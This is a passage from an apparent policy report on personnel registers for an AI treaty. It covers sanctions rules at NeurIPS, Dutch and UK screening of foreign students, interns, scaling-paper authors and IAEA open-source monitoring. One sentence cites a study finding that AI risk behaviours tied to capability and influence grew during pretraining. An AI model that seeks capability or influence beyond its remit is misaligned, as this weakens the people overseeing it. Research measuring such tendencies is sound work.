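Evidence on research output is weaker. Xie and colleagues cite a 28% fall in applications to the National Science Foundation by Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% for all scientists. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the difference is poor evidence of the initiative's effects.

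### A sanctions rule at an AI conference

In March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, announced a rule that effectively barred papers from organisations under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* gives Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC as examples. The rule applied to institutions and did not single out individual researchers.

The reaction went well beyond the affected companies. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned and that the China Computer Federation urged academics to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced a boycott. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*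 (2026) reported that CAST accused the conference of politicising academic affairs.

The rule turned out to be a mistake. NeurIPS said its handbook had linked to a US government sanctions tool much broader than the restrictions it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The organisers responded publicly on 27 March, the day of the boycott announcement, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). They apologised and corrected the policy.

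The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST still would not count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assessed scientists' work. One researcher at a Chinese university, whose collaborators came from several regions and companies, had not decided whether to submit. Submissions were not due until May, so these reports do not show how many papers the conference lost.

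A treaty register could provoke a similar reaction if a government published an overly broad definition and narrowed it later. The people harmed at NeurIPS included Chinese academics whose universities were not under sanctions. The correction did not solve their problem, because a Chinese institution had already adopted its own penalty.

### Would a register without restrictions cost less?

Supporters of lists can fairly reply that these schemes all did more than record names. The pathogen rules could bar someone from a laboratory, the China Initiative could send someone to prison, and the NeurIPS rule could keep a paper out of a conference. A confidential register that left researchers free to work, travel and publish might do far less harm to research.

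Some evidence suggests that vetting need not drive researchers away. Pathogen researchers accepted personal checks fairly readily, even though the checks could end in a refusal. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue on policy grounds, rather than from measurements, that risk-based vetting would let American AI labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers.

The survey by Xie and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of paperwork when no punishment follows. In the previous two years, 42% of respondents had received an inquiry from their own university about their disclosures. In an analysis that controlled for fear and other characteristics, they were no more likely than other respondents to consider leaving or avoiding grants. Inquiries may therefore do little harm in themselves. But if an inquiry made someone afraid, and the fear made them think about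 leaving, controlling for fear would hide that effect.

The China Initiative also weakens the supporters' distinction between recording researchers and restricting them. Many of its cases concerned information that scientists had left off a form, and a scientist could be prosecuted for not declaring a tie that was itself legal. A treaty register would need to penalize false entries, or states could submit them freely. A researcher who forgot to list a visiting post would then have the same worry as the grant applicants, even if the register restricted nothing.

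Confidentiality would help only if researchers believed in it. In the survey, 37% of respondents said one reason they felt unsafe was that the US or Chinese government might target their family, friends or collaborators. The MIRI draft would give both governments the verification authority's information, so a promise of confidentiality would mean little to these researchers.

Negotiators could reduce the fear by letting people correct honest mistakes without penalty and forbidding prosecutors to use the register in unrelated cases. They could also require that researchers who leave the field be removed from the register, as the pathogen programme removes a person's biographical data and fingerprints when their access ends.

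Governments could measure some of the harm to research before committing themselves. They could register AI researchers at a few universities a year before the rest, then compare grant applications, foreign recruitment and departures. But a pilot without penalties would mostly measure the burden of paperwork and would miss the fear of prosecution that many of Xie and colleagues' respondents described.

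## Students and visiting researchers

In most machine-learning groups, doctoral students write the code, run the experiments and know which ones failed, while the professor raises money, suggests ideas and edits the papers. A treaty that listed professors but not students would leave out many of the people who do the hands-on work.

An inspector learns little from knowing that someone is a student, because students include both undergraduates in introductory classes and doctoral students who have spent the summer at OpenAI. A visiting scholar is not enrolled but may have a login for the university's largest cluster. Negotiators would have to choose between listing people by status and listing them by what they can access.

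### Why students might belong on a list

Students often move between universities and companies. During an internship, a doctoral student may learn which methods still help in very large models, which is hard to find out on a small cluster. A confidentiality agreement can stop the student from publishing this, but the student may still remember it when choosing experiments back at the university. Students also bring methods from their universities to companies, and many stay at those companies. Frazier and Chandar warn that AI companies are drawing away students as well as professors. An inspector tracing how a banned method had spread would want to know who had moved between universities and companies.

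Former interns could also be useful witnesses. They see a project from the inside for a few months and then leave, so they have less to lose by talking than permanent staff, unless they hope for a job offer.

### Why they might not

A typical summer internship lasts about 12 weeks, or 84 days. If a personnel list were updated every 90 days, like the chip register in the MIRI draft, an intern could arrive and leave between two updates.

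Students also have little authority. They seldom decide whether a group accepts a confidential contract, and they may not know who is paying for their work. The two graduate students in the Roth case got the restricted data from their professor.

Students and visiting researchers are poorly protected if someone misuses the list. A doctoral student needs a supervisor's support to finish the degree, and a foreign student usually has to stay enrolled to keep a visa. Few could afford a long legal dispute with a government. A professor with a permanent post can object to an unfair entry at much less risk.

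### UN rules on teaching Iranians and North Koreans

The Security Council has already made rules about students, though it based them on nationality. Its resolution 1737 of December 2006, on Iran's nuclear programme, calls upon states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in subjects that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to nuclear weapon delivery systems (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006).

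In an annex to the same resolution, the Council named 12 people it had connected to the nuclear and missile programmes, including the rector of a defence university. States had to notify a UN committee when any of the 12 entered or crossed their territory. The Council covered students as a national group instead of naming them individually.

The Security Council's resolution on North Korea ten years later was firmer. Resolution 1737 "calls upon" states to prevent the teaching, while resolution 2270 "decides" that they "shall prevent" it, which is the Council's usual wording for a binding duty. The subjects it names include "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). Later that year, resolution 2321 added fields such as advanced materials science and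 electrical engineering, and made clear that the list was not exhaustive.

The Iran resolutions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the deal included a procedure for restoring them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started it in August 2025. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and the six earlier resolutions, including 1737, returned in late September. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2026), a rule in the Dutch government gazette, gives this account. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the return was lawful, so governments disagree about whether the request concerning Iranian students is in force.

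### The Dutch ban

The Netherlands turned such a request into national law. From 2008 it barred Iranian nationals from certain master's courses and from five nuclear sites unless they had an exemption. Kernenergie in Nederland identifies the sites as the research reactors at Delft and Petten, the Borssele power station, the uranium enrichment company Urenco and the radioactive waste store COVRA. No other country had banned Iranian students from these subjects, according to a Dutch broadcaster cited in DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010).

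The ban also applied to Dutch citizens who held an Iranian passport. Nasser Kalantar, a nuclear physicist with both nationalities, had worked at the University of Groningen since 1993. UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology* reports that he could no longer attend meetings at sites such as Petten, and that some of his doctoral students had the same problem. The University of Twente went further than the law and for a time refused all students from Iran, because it thought it could not keep them out of open lectures.

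Kalantar and two others, a student and a doctoral student, took the state to court and won in February 2010. The government appealed and lost again in April 2011. According to the claimants' press release, *Gerechtshof*, the appeal court found the exclusion ineffective and thought the stigma had reduced all three claimants' chances of a scientific post or doctoral project. The court said that if the state wanted to protect secrets better, it should take measures that applied to everyone.

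In a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), the foreign minister said the ruling protected only the people who had sued, and that the state would keep applying the rule to other students. He also argued that the distinction by nationality came directly from resolution 1737, which was a reasonable reading, since the resolution does refer to "Iranian nationals".

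The Supreme Court rejected the argument on 14 December 2012. It held that the state could comply with the sanctions without treating Iranians differently, as other countries had done (DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012)). The ban therefore violated the prohibition of discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights (Univers, 2012).

The ruling also matters for treaties in general. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter duties priority over its other international obligations. The Supreme Court nevertheless decided that Dutch courts could fully review national measures that carry out Security Council decisions. Busstra (2014), in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, criticises the court for following two European courts too easily instead of developing its own reasoning. Busstra worked at the Dutch foreign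 ministry, which had lost the case. An ordinary AI treaty would not have the Charter's priority, so a government would find it even harder to use the treaty to defend a discriminatory list.

### Screening everyone instead

After the ruling, Iranian students still needed a permit for nine master's degrees (DutchNews, *The Netherlands continues to discriminate against Iranian students*, 2013). The education minister told parliament in May 2013 that 13 students had applied for exemptions so far. Four turned out not to need one, two received one and seven did not (van Dijk, Van Meenen and Bussemaker, *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)*, 2013).

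In November 2013 the Dutch government dropped the nationality test. Anyone, including a Dutch citizen, now needed an exemption to study or research the most sensitive subjects, though the rule didn't cover bachelor's courses. The annex in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013) had only six entries, all at Delft University of Technology, including reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics and a student rocket project. Once the rule affected Dutch students too, officials had a good reason to define the subjects narrowly.

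The definitions were broader when the Netherlands revived the embargo in March 2026. The new annex had 14 entries, many as broad as "advanced physics". One repeats the phrase about computer simulation and "related computer sciences" from the North Korea resolution, and a machine-learning group could reasonably wonder whether it was covered. The rule applies to every nationality, but officials use applicants' data to look for personal or professional networks in Iran, so an Iranian student is still likely to face more questions than a Dutch one.

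A neutral rule also involves many more people. Between 2019 and the mid-2020s, Dutch institutions submitted over 2,000 exemption requests under the embargoes on Iran, North Korea and Russia. Officials rejected two immediately and identified a heightened risk in another 13, according to Ad Valvas' *Knowledge embargo*. Together, these were less than 1% of requests, whereas seven of the nine Iranian students who had needed an exemption earlier were refused. The government then planned to screen about 8,000 master's students and researchers a year in a wider range of fields, including generative AI. This would have been about 20 times the earlier annual number.

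In June 2026 the Dutch education minister concluded that such broad screening was not feasible. The coalition had wanted to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU, but this was legally untenable, according to the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026). The minister is now studying a narrower version and alternatives to screening.

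The letter describes problems that an AI list would share. The education inspectorate, which was to enforce the law, asked what "access" meant. Universities would have had to publish their decisions about which departments were sensitive, which would have shown a foreign intelligence service where to look. Few people had the expertise to make those decisions. The minister also thought there was little point in screening only some of a project's members if all of them had access to the same technology.

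Nationality is an even worse criterion for an AI treaty than it was for the Iran sanctions, which concerned a single country. An American student could help a secret American project as easily as a Chinese student could help a Chinese one. If each government mainly listed the other's citizens, inspectors would have many foreign students' names but little information about the host country's own researchers.

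### The British certificate

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) uses both subject and nationality to decide who needs clearance. Students and researchers from most countries need a certificate from the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office before they start certain sensitive work. The UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts nationals of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and EU members. For everyone else, the scheme covers research and research degrees in artificial intelligence and computer science, but not a taught master's in AI.

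An Indian and an American doctoral student could therefore do the same experiments in the same laboratory, and only the Indian student would need a certificate. Dual nationals are exempt if one of their passports is from an exempt country, so Kalantar, who is Dutch as well as Iranian, would not need one. A legal challenge like his would probably be harder in the UK, because the scheme works mainly through visas, and immigration law routinely distinguishes between nationalities.

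FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* deals with visitors more clearly than the treaty drafts do. It requires a researcher visiting for up to 12 months to have a certificate before starting work, and the host institution has to check it. Students need a new certificate if their supervisor or course content changes, or if the end of their course moves back by three months or more. Updating an AI register at every change of supervisor would create a lot of paperwork and give inspectors almost no information.

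The scheme has a more serious gap at companies, because it covers only employers that are also licensed to sponsor foreign students, in practice mainly universities. A Chinese doctoral student would need a certificate to train small models at a British university, but not for an internship at an AI company without such a licence. The internship matters much more to inspectors interested in frontier AI.

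ATAS receives nearly 40,000 applications a year and rejected about 3% in 2024, an FCDO spokesperson said in Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*. That would be roughly 1,200 refusals a year. The spokesperson said 98% of applications took no more than 30 working days, but in October 2022 one university had 89 students still waiting for clearance after the usual start of term. A treaty list could avoid such delays if institutions only had to notify inspectors after someone arrived, but would cause them if the person had to wait for approval.

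The FCDO already holds applicants' employment histories, publications and sources of funding. If the British government used these files as a list of academic AI researchers, the list would leave out people with only British nationality, Americans and most Europeans.

### Four people and four rules

Instead of using nationality, a treaty could list everyone enrolled in an AI-related degree, everyone who can use a declared cluster, everyone with access to a company's unpublished frontier methods, or everyone with a technical role in a training run above 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. The table shows whom each rule would cover.

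| Person | Enrolment | Declared cluster | Unpublished methods | Large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate on a machine-learning course | Yes | Only if coursework runs on the university's cluster | No | No |
| Doctoral student training small models on the group's own chips | Yes | No | No, unless a company shares its methods | No |
| Doctoral student interning at a frontier company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the project |
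| Visiting scholar with access to the host's cluster | No | Yes | No, unless the host has a company's methods | Only if the scholar works on one |

The rules differ least on the intern, who is probably the person inspectors would most want to find, and most on the undergraduate and the visiting scholar. A rule based on enrolment would list the undergraduate, who has seen nothing secret, but miss the visiting scholar, who may have enough computing power to train a fairly large model.

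The cluster rule is also too broad if having a login is enough to be listed. If a university's declared cluster served mainly climate scientists, the rule would cover every climate student with an account and perhaps a whole undergraduate class. Negotiators could instead list only people whose allocation was large enough for a run of 10²² FLOP, which takes about 2,800 hours of H100 time. A student who used 20 hours for coursework would not be listed.

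The rule on unpublished methods needs a similar limit. Every doctoral student has access to their own unpublished methods, so the rule makes sense only if it is restricted to confidential methods that a frontier developer has shared with the student.

These limits would make the list much shorter. In a hypothetical computer science department with 1,000 undergraduates and 200 doctoral students, ten of the doctoral students are interns at frontier companies, and 30 others have large allocations on the cluster, as do five visiting scholars. A rule based on enrolment would list all 1,200 students but none of the visitors. The two access rules would list 45 people, including the visitors.

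No access rule would cover a doctoral student who trains small models, even if that student discovered a much cheaper way to train large ones. This is the main weakness of listing by access. Listing by enrolment would cover the student, but only as one of 1,200 names from a single department.

### Who would report them

It would be simplest for whoever grants the access to report it. The company would report an intern, the cluster's operator would report someone with a large allocation, and the organisation applying for permission for a large run would report the team working on it. The student's university might not know about an internship, particularly if the student had taken leave.

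This would also settle who declares a visiting scholar. The host would report a visitor who used its cluster, and the home institution would report the visitor only if it had also given them access. If the host country had not joined the treaty, nobody would report the visitor, and inspectors would have to rely on the scholar's publications or on colleagues at home.

Someone who interned at two companies and had a university allocation would have three entries, so the register would need a way to match them. Many researchers have an ORCID number, a free identifier that distinguishes authors with similar names. Institutions could report this number instead of a passport number, and the register would not need to record nationality.

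### When entries would lapse

A visiting researcher listed for having access to computing power could come off the list as soon as their account closed, because they could no longer use the chips. A student listed because of their enrolment could come off at graduation. An intern who had learned a confidential method would have to stay on the list for some time after leaving, because they would still know the method.

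How long former interns should stay on the list depends on how quickly the secrets they learned lose their value. Suppose an intern learns a method that halves the computation needed for training. If efficiency elsewhere triples every year, other researchers will catch up in about seven and a half months. If a treaty slows efficiency gains to 20% a year, catching up will take almost four years. A strict halt would therefore give inspectors a reason to keep someone who did a 12-week internship on the list for longer, perhaps for the rest of their doctorate.

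Negotiators could shorten an intern's time on the list by removing the entry once the company publishes the method the intern worked on. They could also make every entry expire on a fixed date unless the reporting institution gives a reason to renew it. Otherwise many entries would probably stay on the list, since a company has little reason to remember an intern who left two years ago, and the former intern may not know whom to ask.

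## Authors of influential scaling papers

A scaling paper measures how a model's performance changes with its size, its training data or the computing power behind it, and developers use such papers to plan their largest training runs. Researchers who write these papers are easy to find because they put their names on their results, unlike former interns, whose work was confidential. A treaty could therefore list the researchers who wrote the most influential papers, including those at universities.

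### How a scaling law guides a training run

Researchers judge a language model partly by its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of each input. For the number of parameters, N, their law is:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The laws for data and compute have the same form. Each assumes that the model has enough of the other inputs. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the trends continue.

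| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 1,000,000-fold |

Because improvement takes so much compute, developers need to divide it well between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they favoured size, even though data has the larger exponent, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

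Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper behind the Chinchilla scaling laws, disagreed. They concluded that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the compute. To test this, they took the compute budget of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and spent it on a smaller model, Chinchilla, with more data. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives similar totals for the two:

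Gopher: 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 67.6% on a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%. It also took less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues think the earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

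A scaling law also lets a developer predict the result of a large training run before paying for it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Being able to do this would be valuable to a secret project that had enough chips for only one large run, so inspectors might reasonably want to know who has this skill.

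### Four papers and 50 authors

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), was an important predecessor to the papers by Kaplan and Hoffmann. It found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did similar work for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers.

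| Paper | Authors | Affiliations | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | 9 | All Baidu Research | About 50 years of GPU time, spread over many small models |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 10 | All OpenAI, one also Johns Hopkins University | Models of up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 22 | DeepMind | Over 400 models, plus a test run of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
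| Khatri and colleagues | 9 | Six give a university, three Meta and one another company (one author gives two) | Over 400,000 GPU-hours |

Only the two later papers clearly needed frontier-scale computing power. Fifty years of GPU time was a lot in 2017, but if the chips were about as fast as an Nvidia P100, 16 H100s could now repeat the work in under two weeks. Kaplan and colleagues' largest models were the size of GPT-2. Training each one for the paper's usual length took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in a day.

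Hoffmann and colleagues' test run would take the same 16 chips about 14 months. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for their largest run, as many as DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning of its R1-Zero model, and their chips were newer. They say that depending on experiments of this size "sidelines most of the academic community".

Seven of the 50 authors list a university affiliation, but six of them also have a stated link to a company. The author from Johns Hopkins also lists OpenAI. Of the six university authors on the reinforcement-learning paper, four have a note saying they did the work at Meta, and a fifth also lists Meta as an employer. A rule requiring companies to report everyone with access to their chips or confidential methods would probably have covered all but one of the 50.

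University groups can still do scaling research on their own. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors, all affiliated with Stanford. They studied how to train a model when text is scarce but compute is plentiful, and found a combination of known techniques that needed about a fifth as much data as the standard recipe to reach the same predicted loss. The largest model they tuned had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 200 million tokens, repeated eight times. Training it took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 14 minutes on 16 H100s.

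The best argument for listing authors is that an authorship rule would cover this group, which a chip threshold might well miss. But Google supplied the computing power through a research programme, so inspectors could also have learned about the group from Google.

### The case for using authorship

Papers are public, so inspectors would not have to rely on a government to name its own experts. When Iraq left people off its lists, UN inspectors noticed mainly because they had years of their own records. Scaling papers would give AI inspectors some independent records from the start. A government cannot easily remove the papers, because archives and readers abroad have copies. Researchers could also check why they were listed and dispute mistakes.

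However, publication makes the authors less important to a secret project. Anyone can read Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and use its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter without contacting them. The ratio is also becoming outdated. Kim and colleagues note that developers now train some small models on 2,000 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. The authors may have unpublished practical knowledge, such as how to keep a large run from failing, but many people who have never written a scaling paper have learned this by training large models.

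Negotiators would also have to define "influential". Citation counts, the obvious measure, may identify a paper only after its methods have become standard, because a paper usually takes years to collect many citations. Citations also don't show whether a result was right. Hoffmann and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues repeatedly, largely to correct the earlier paper's advice on dividing compute between model size and training data.

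### Whom the criterion gets wrong

An author may have done only a small or specialised part of the work. According to the statement of contributions by Kaplan and colleagues, two people led the research, four developed the software for training transformers, three prepared the text datasets, one ran experiments on an older kind of network, and one gave guidance. One person worked on both the software and the datasets, so there were ten authors in total. An authorship rule would treat all ten alike, although a secret project might want the software developers much more than the person who ran the experiments on the older network.

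The criterion also misses people who know a great deal but publish nothing. Engineers who keep a large cluster working may never write a paper, and companies can keep their scaling research private. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave the form of the equation it used to predict the model's loss, but not the fitted numbers. A company that published nothing would have no one on the list, even if an open competitor doing the same work had dozens of people on it.

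People who criticise or check others' results would also be on the list. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and disputed their confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) fits scaling laws to four existing sets of results, including points that another organisation had read off the graphs in Meta's Llama 3 report. This kind of analysis takes statistical skill but can be done on an ordinary computer, and it is poor evidence that someone could run a frontier training project.

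Some scaling papers are about safety. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) examines how differences in performance change with scale, using 255 models each trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. It reports that AI risk behaviours related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not. A treaty authority would want more research like this, but a rule covering all scaling research would list the paper's authors alongside people trying to build stronger models.

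A careless official could also merge the entries of two people with similar names. One OpenAI author of the 2020 paper and one DeepMind author of the 2022 paper have the same first name and nearly the same surname. Open projects may not name every contributor. The citation for Delphi, a set of models that the Marin project trained to study scaling, lists one person and then "Marin Community", according to Marin's web page for one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

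### Listing people for old and lawful work

The nine Baidu authors published in 2017, when no government had proposed restricting such research. If a treaty listed them a decade later, they would have new duties because of work that was lawful and open when they did it. The MIRI draft has the same problem because it sets no time limit on past research.

Supporters could reply that being listed is not a punishment, and that a government may want to know who has a dangerous skill, however innocently they learned it. This is fair if the list only records names and employers, but much weaker if being listed also brings monitoring or affects visas and jobs.

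Having written an old paper is also weak evidence of what someone is doing now. Scher proposes interviews to find out whether a researcher did banned work after the restrictions took effect. A paper from 2017 might help an inspector choose whom to interview, but writing it could not have been a violation.

### Would authors stop publishing?

A researcher could avoid the list by keeping a result private, so the rule would reward secrecy. Companies already have commercial reasons to withhold scaling results, and this would give them another. Academics need publications to get jobs, so they would be more likely to switch research topics, avoid the word "scaling" or publish under a group name like Delphi's. Students who had prepared the data might ask their supervisor to leave them off the paper, and would then lose credit for their work.

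How many people did this would depend largely on whether they feared prosecution for a mistake on the form, as some academics of Chinese origin did after the China Initiative.

A fixed cut-off date would reduce the problem. If the list covered only papers published before the treaty, nobody could avoid being listed by withholding a new one. But the list would go out of date quickly, and researchers might suspect that governments would later move the date.

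If supporters of a halt want fewer scaling papers, a ban or a review before publication would achieve that more directly than an authorship rule. Such a rule would also discourage papers the treaty allowed, including safety research and corrections of earlier mistakes, and inspectors would lose some of their best public information.

### How nuclear inspectors use scientific papers

The IAEA has long used scientific papers to look for undeclared nuclear work. In *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department of Safeguards*, Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009) describe analysts who reviewed hundreds of items a day and compiled more than 100 files a year on individual states. Their main database arranged public information by stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment. The analysts compared this information with governments' declarations,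 inspection reports and satellite images.

Papers are especially useful for checking declarations of research that involves no nuclear material, because inspectors have nothing to measure. Barletta and colleagues explain that this check depends largely on public sources. Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018) suggest in *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities* that such sources could become the main way to identify undeclared activities.

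The agency does pay attention to authors. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes using bibliographic records and patents to map research collaborations within and between countries. Such a map could resemble an informal personnel list, but being on it does not require scientists to register, report a change of job or attend an interview. However, they may not know they are on the map and so cannot correct it.

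Scher thinks this practice would adapt well to public AI research. It might also expose people who broke a ban openly, for example by publishing their findings out of conviction. AI papers have one advantage for inspectors, which is that they often give both the size of a model and the amount of training data. Delphi's largest model, for example, has 25 billion parameters, and Marin trained it on 600 billion tokens:

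6 × (2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹¹) = 9 × 10²² FLOP

This is nine times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Under that treaty, an inspector who read about such a run could check whether anyone had approved it and whether the developer had declared a large enough cluster. If not, the inspector could contact the authors even if nobody had registered them beforehand, because their names would normally be on the paper.

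Papers can mislead inspectors too. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that false information, deliberate or accidental, could compromise the analysis of scientific literature. For example, a government could have its researchers exaggerate what a small cluster had achieved. Inspectors would therefore need to check a suspicious paper against chip records before accusing anyone.

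### What a rule on current work would catch

A rule could instead cover people who are now planning or running large training projects, whether or not they have published. It would include a company engineer who has never written a paper, a physicist who joined a frontier project last month and the staff of a company that keeps all its results private, all of whom an authorship rule would miss. It would cover the Baidu authors from 2017 only if they still did such work, and it would leave out the critics who reanalyse other people's graphs.

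The rule would need careful wording, because people can study scaling without a large run. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to groups of runs that each used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. According to *Ambiguous Fits*, the 81 smaller Delphi runs used for fitting were all below 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Negotiators could apply the threshold to the combined compute of all the runs in a study, though a project as small as Kim and colleagues' might still fall below it.

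A rule based on current work would also drop people who had left the field but could still help a secret project. A declared developer would report hiring one of them, but nobody would report it if the person joined a hidden developer. An authorship list would then help only if inspectors noticed that the person had disappeared. To notice, they would need to know where the person had been working, which a list of old papers would not show.
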